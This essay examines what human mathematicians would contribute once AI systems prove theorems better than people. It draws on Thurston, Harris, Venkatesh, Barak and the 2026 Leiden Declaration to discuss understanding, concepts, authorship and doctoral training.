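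These six prominent people are not a random sample of the profession. Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the July congress and found many of them optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Even in a random sample of 20 mathematicians, if half expected machines to surpass people, the true share in the profession could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Mathematicians may also influence one another's opinions. One researcher told Coda Story anonymously that "the social pressure to agree with Terry Tao is really strong".

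## What human mathematicians would do after being surpassed

If Tsimerman is right that machines will soon prove theorems better than any person, how much mathematicians would lose depends on what they were producing. William Thurston, a geometer who won a Fields Medal in 1982, thought they produced understanding.

In 2010 a student asked on MathOverflow what someone who was no Gauss or Euler could contribute to mathematics. Bessis quotes Thurston's reply: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston wrote that even Fermat's Last Theorem matters less for what it states than for the ideas people developed because of it. He had argued in a 1994 paper, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that mathematics advances when people understand it better.

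The Riemann proof shows that a theorem can be proved before anyone understands it. According to Hadari and Koberda (2026) in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, mathematicians gained knowledge when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November. Hadari and Koberda define knowledge as results together with the arguments and evidence that support them. Nobody, including Alpöge, yet had understanding, which means grasping how the ideas depend on each other clearly enough to ask useful questions about them.

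### Can a machine beat humans at mathematics?

Michael Harris goes further than Thurston. In his 2021 slides, Harris calls mathematics "a way of being human" and asks what it could mean for a machine to beat people at it. His argument is roughly this:

1. A machine can beat people only at something with a goal, and with some way of telling who has come closer to it.
2. If mathematics is a means to an end, such as a supply of true theorems, a machine might reach that end sooner.
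3. If people do mathematics for its own sake, there is no such end to reach.
4. So predictions that machines will beat mathematicians already assume that mathematics is a means to an end.

Harris thinks that if ten specialists wrote out Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, they would produce ten different versions, each leaving out some details, and all ten would call the result Wiles's proof. He concludes that the published proof is the start of an open-ended conversation, so it makes little sense to treat it as a finished product. In a June 2026 essay for Boston Review, he describes mathematics as a gift economy, in which an idea counts only if people can freely share it. He also recalls that the geometer Pierre Deligne chose his career when he learned that he could earn a living by playing.

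Harris is right that the word "beat" assumes a goal. But his third line protects mathematics only because no machine could be better at being human, and one could say the same of weaving. Weaving by hand is still a good way of being human, but weavers lost their living to the power loom. Harris objects to this comparison because he doesn't think theorems are like textiles. They are alike in one respect, though, because an engineer can use a theorem no matter who proved it. Explaining also has a goal, and readers can tell when they have learned more from one explanation than from another.

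### What universities paid for

Universities have mostly rewarded theorems, which is a more awkward fact for both men. Bessis agrees with Thurston, but he describes an "honor code" under which definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He is exaggerating, though G. H. Hardy did call exposition work for "second-rate minds". In a comment on his blog, Bessis adds that many mathematicians value teaching and exposition except when hiring, and that almost all large prizes are for proving theorems.

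His own career is an example. He thinks his most innovative work was a preprint he never submitted to a journal, particularly two of its definitions. One of them was the key to his solution of a classical problem about reflection groups, but he became known for the solution rather than the definition.

This system worked because a hard theorem was good evidence that its author had found a new idea. It stops working if a machine can supply the theorem. Thurston could still be right, since a university that wants understanding can pay for theorems because they are easier to judge. But mathematicians who now say that understanding was always the goal will have to persuade someone to pay for it directly.

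Machines may also learn to explain mathematics. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, warns in *Math after AI* that anyone counting on AI to be inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories will be disappointed. Thurston's view requires that people understand the mathematics, but a machine could explain it to them. If a machine explained the Riemann proof better than any mathematician could, more people would understand it, and by Thurston's standard mathematics would have advanced.

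### Venkatesh on axioms and concepts

In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh expects the practice of mathematics to change, whereas Harris treats it as a single practice that people either keep or lose. Venkatesh starts with an earlier attempt to make mathematics mechanical. In 1899 David Hilbert published axioms for geometry that were meant to work even if one replaced "point, line, plane" with "table, chair, beer glass". American mathematicians then spent about thirty years looking for different sets of axioms for the same structures, which they called postulational analysis. Edward Huntington defined a group with three axioms in 1902 and soon afterwards with four, Eliakim Moore used five, and Leonard Dickson found another set of four.

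Huntington later explained to non-mathematicians which parts of this work the axioms do not settle. If ab means "a and b" and a′ means "not a", then (a′b′)′ means "not neither", or "a or b", which Huntington wrote as a ∨ b. Once somebody asks what a(b ∨ c) equals, the axioms allow only one answer, ab ∨ ac. But they don't require anyone to ask, or to give (a′b′)′ a name. "And" and "not" can build sixteen different operations on two statements, and English has everyday words for only a few of them. Huntington attributed the choice of definitions, questions and axioms to "human volition".

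He was right that the axioms don't determine these choices. This separates choice from logic, but it doesn't separate machines from people, because the axioms don't determine people's choices either. A program could detect which combinations recur in its proofs and name them.

Computers later took over postulational analysis, and the results show what happens when nobody chooses with a human reader in mind. In 1993 William McCune, who later proved the Robbins conjecture with EQP, published a definition of a group that needs only one axiom:

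x·(y·(((z·z⁻¹)·(u·y)⁻¹)·x))⁻¹ = u

Checking that every group obeys this axiom is easy. Since z·z⁻¹ is the identity and (u·y)⁻¹ is y⁻¹·u⁻¹, the outer bracket simplifies to u⁻¹·x. Its inverse is x⁻¹·u, and multiplying by x on the left gives u. The converse, that anything obeying the axiom is a group, is much harder to prove. McCune's program proved it in about thirty lines, and Venkatesh prints the first three as a challenge to work out how each follows from the one before. He says he could never use this definition in a course, although it is logically equivalent to the ones he does use.

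His main claim is that concepts save mental effort, and that machines compete with concepts because they save effort too. He compares his own solution of a 2024 Olympiad problem with AlphaProof's. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a stays the same once n is large enough. For a = 2 and b = 3 it is 35 when n = 5 and 1 when n = 6, and it never settles. The only solution is a = b = 1. AlphaProof worked with remainders on division by ab + 1, and a short proof on those lines goes like this:

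1. Let N = ab + 1. On division by N, ab has the same remainder as −1, so a and b share no factors with N. Some power m therefore makes both a^m and b^m leave a remainder of 1.
2. If n is one less than a multiple of m, a^n behaves like 1/a, which is −b. So N divides a^n + b, and in the same way it divides b^n + a. This happens for infinitely many n, so if the greatest common divisor settles, it settles on a multiple of N.
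3. If n is a multiple of m, a^n and b^n behave like 1. So N divides 1 + b and 1 + a. But ab + 1 can divide b + 1 only if a = 1, and it can divide a + 1 only if b = 1.

Venkatesh worked with one prime at a time, as number theorists learn to do. He showed that ab + 1 could have no odd prime factor, then finished by looking at remainders on division by 4. AlphaProof in effect handled all the prime factors of ab + 1 together. People like primes because remainders on division by a prime can themselves be divided almost like ordinary numbers. On division by 6, however, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 leave the same remainder, so one can't cancel the 2. Venkatesh finds such arithmetic a strain, and he made a mistake of this kind in his first attempt at the problem. Such arithmetic may be no harder for a machine, which would then have less reason to single out primes.

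If machines do the routine work, he expects people to drop some concepts and adapt others for communicating with machines. He once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative, and he would not have bothered if a machine could have determined the sign. He thinks that today's mathematicians and those of the near future might barely understand each other.

Algebraic geometers rewrote the language of their subject several times in the twentieth century. Brian Conrad of Stanford has written that nobody should ever again have to read André Weil's 1946 foundations of the field. People made those changes over decades and then taught them to students, but machines might change the language faster than anyone could learn it.

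Some concepts that people chose to save labour have turned out to be useful for other reasons. Heinrich Weber did long calculations by hand, so he worked with a function, f, that gave small numbers. In one case its value is a root of x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2. The function j, which modern number theorists prefer, leads instead to a cubic with a coefficient of about 650 trillion. In 1952 Kurt Heegner used relations between Weber's functions to solve a famous problem of Gauss's. Someone with a computer would have had no reason to choose f for its small numbers, though a machine might have tried hundreds of other functions and found something better.

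### A library of every proof

Daniel Litt named his essay on First Proof, *Mathematics in the library of Babel*, after a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that contains every possible 410-page book, nearly all of them gibberish. A mathematical version of the library would contain every correct formal proof and nothing else.

In a sense this library already exists, because a program that tried every string of symbols in order of length would eventually print every proof. Nobody would ever need to prove anything again, but a reader would still have plenty to do:

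1. **Choose a question.** Most of the books are pointless. The sums of two numbers below a million would fill a trillion of them, and reading one a second would take over 30,000 years.
2. **Find a book that answers it.** The shelves are in order of length, so this could mean searching through all the shorter ones. A catalogue number that picked out one string of a million zeros and ones from all the others would usually need about a million digits itself.
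3. **Choose between proofs.** Every theorem has infinitely many, because one can always add a detour.
4. **Understand the proof.**
5. **See what else it is good for.**

Theorem-proving machines are getting very good at finding proofs. They could also choose between proofs, at first by length and later by how much readers learned from each. The unit distance proof shows that a model can connect ideas from distant areas of mathematics. Choosing questions is harder because somebody has to want the answer, but a machine could predict what mathematicians would want to know, or pursue whatever helped with questions mathematicians had already asked.

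A machine might understand a proof in its own way, but it can't understand it for the reader, any more than it could learn French for someone. So people would always have proofs left to understand, but they would do this as readers, who aren't usually paid.

Litt, whom Bessis quotes, found that the main ideas in the AI solutions submitted to First Proof in February were often unclear. Human authors tended to invent useful objects and terms as they went along, while the models "usually just plow ahead". That was a fair criticism of the models of early 2026, but it doesn't describe a permanent limit.

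### Which futures would survive

The most modest proposal is for people to concentrate on digesting machine proofs, as they have already done with the unit distance proof and the Jacobian counterexample.

Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into two layers. One is intelligible, like Lean's library Mathlib. The other, which he calls "Mathslop", consists of results that are certainly true but whose proofs no human has understood. The 250,000-page Riemann proof would start in the second layer and might move to the first. If machines became good at explaining, they could presumably move any single result to the first layer on request. The second layer could still grow, because people have limited time to read.

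People could also do mathematics as a game, as Zeilberger suggested when he compared it to sport. Barak points out that chess is thriving even though programs play far better than people. But a mathematical problem, unlike a chess game, stays solved, so players would have to rediscover known results without looking them up, as Olympiad contestants do now. Many people would enjoy that, but it would support far fewer professionals than universities do.

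Barak begins with how mathematicians used to make a living. Archimedes advised a king, the Medici supported Galileo, Fermat worked in law, and Newton worked at the Royal Mint. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians won jobs through equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret. Mathematicians have survived big changes in who paid them and for what, and Barak thinks they can do so again. He expects teaching to matter as much as ever, because people will need education to stay in control of powerful machines. He also expects new abstractions to keep machine results understandable, just as abstraction lets undergraduates learn quantum mechanics.

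Barak also argues that nobody can predict which research will be useful. Hardy wrote in 1940 that no one had found a warlike use for number theory, which later became the basis of much cryptography. Even if communities of machines could do curiosity-driven research as well as people, it would take decades to find out, so Barak thinks it unwise to replace people soon. This is a good reason to keep human researchers in the meantime, but it gives no reason to expect them to choose research better than machines would. A cautious funder could support both.

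Barak rejects the opposite proposal, Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Weinreich wants departments to reserve posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. Barak asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a result found with AI. If it could, the label would mean little, and if it couldn't, its author would have to ignore a growing part of the subject.

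Hadari and Koberda also suggest building communities of artificial mathematicians with different abilities and aims, to see which concepts they all arrive at. This could test Venkatesh's idea that primes stand out partly because of human psychology. Their other suggestion is stewardship, which means keeping human mathematics going for later generations even if progress no longer depends on it.

The table shows what would be left of each proposal as machines improved.

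| Proposal | If machines also explain better | If they also choose questions better |
|---|---|---|
| Digestion | People read the explanations but no longer need to write them | The same |
| Two layers | Machines maintain the readable layer | Machines could also decide what goes into it |
| Game | Survives | Survives |
| Barak: teaching | Survives where students want a human teacher | The same |
| Barak: curiosity | Survives | Survives as a pleasure, but is harder to justify by its uses |
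| Artificial communities | Survives | Machines would design better experiments |
| Stewardship | Survives | Survives |

The mathematics that survives in both columns is the kind people do because they want people to do it. That is close to Harris's position, so he seems to be right about which part of mathematics machines can't take over. His case is weaker if he expects it to support a profession of today's size.

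Training AI models is already a new kind of job for mathematicians. In January the firm Handshake AI offered mathematicians in Harris's department between $185 and $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarise research. Harris calls this a textbook case of alienated labour, because the results belong entirely to whoever commissioned them. The job would also disappear once the models no longer needed human judges.

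### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have begun to say publicly what they want. In September 2025 a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists met in the Netherlands, and in June 2026 they published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. Harris was one of them. It includes the following principles:

- Mathematicians can choose whether and how to use AI in their research.
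- Credit and responsibility belong to people, and mathematicians should not give either to automated systems.
- Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
- They should not help to develop technology for warfare, oppression or mass surveillance, or to undermine democracy.
- They should help to explain AI-assisted methods and results to the public, a duty that Collas (2026) gives as his reason for writing about AI at all.

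It also covers authors' rights and the environmental and social costs of AI. Its drafters ranged from people who avoid AI completely to people who work with AI companies. Harris reports that they had to compromise over what to expect of the industry but agreed completely on the clause about warfare and surveillance.

The International Mathematical Union and Terence Tao endorsed the Declaration. By the end of July more than 3,300 people had signed it, as Harris reports in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026). None listed Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation.

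Gowers and Thomas Hales had not signed it either, although Gowers called it an important and positive contribution. Both objected to the clause on authorship and cited the unit distance counterexample as a result whose rightful author is an AI. Gowers imagines a system that reads the literature, picks problems, solves them and formalises the solutions, leaving nothing for a person to take credit for. OpenAI has similarly said that it would be misleading to claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely.

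Harris replies that an author has to intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody would call the blocks its author. He also regards authorship as a social convention, which mathematicians will have to settle politically rather than deduce.

The two sides could probably agree on more than this suggests, because credit and responsibility can be separated. A journal could state that a model found the proof, list no author for it, and still name a person who answers for the paper. That would meet Gowers's demand for honesty without treating a machine as a colleague. It would not satisfy anyone who thinks it is unjust to deny the machine credit, but neither Gowers nor OpenAI seems to claim that.

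### Students whose first problems a machine can solve

A doctoral student's first research problem normally produces a small new result, teaches the student how to do research, and shows future employers that the student can do it. Machines affect these three purposes differently.

Of the things mathematicians contribute, new results are the easiest for AI to replace. In the spring, GPT-5.5 Pro took less than two hours to produce work that Gowers compared to a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis. A supervisor can no longer assume that a modest open problem will stay open for the years a student needs to work on it.

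Students have always learned from exercises that their teachers could solve, and they could learn from research problems that machines can solve. They would have to avoid asking a machine for the answer, which would take unusual self-discipline when other students were asking and publishing more. If a machine could always provide the answer soon, it would also be hard to practise the important skill of carrying on when nobody knows whether a statement is true.

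AI does the most damage to papers as evidence for employers. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* recounts a case from late September 2026, when a journal asked one of the article's authors for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. He came to suspect that AI had written all of it, and a note disclosing some help from AI was too vague to settle the matter. Hadari and Koberda point out that a person may write a whole paper mechanically, with little understanding, and may deeply understand a result that AI generated. But readers can no longer presume, as they once did, that an author has engaged with the mathematics.

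A thesis has the same problem, which an examiner can partly solve by asking the student why the theorem needs a certain assumption, or what goes wrong in a slightly different case. Someone who only copied the proof will struggle to answer. These questions test understanding more directly than a thesis does, so they would also reward what Thurston thought mathematicians were producing. They would not show that the student could have found the proof alone, but employers may care less about that if nobody works alone any more.

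The larger danger is that few people will become mathematicians. By Harris's count, the United States has already lost about 200 mathematics PhDs this year to cuts in graduate programmes that were unrelated to AI. The people who can now understand machine proofs learned how by proving things themselves. If mathematicians' careers last forty years and their ages are evenly spread, a field that stops training students will lose half its experts in twenty years. Harris also cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which heavy reliance on AI can eventually destroy all human knowledge. The model is simplified and its result is not a forecast, but such a collapse would start with a similar shortage of experts.

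Mathematicians once left a field because of another human's success. In the 1970s, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject, and most people working on it soon left. In his 1994 paper, he wrote that the subject still had good questions. He thought part of the trouble was that his papers had given others his results but not his way of thinking. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining how he thought and proved fewer theorems himself, and this time other mathematicians joined in.
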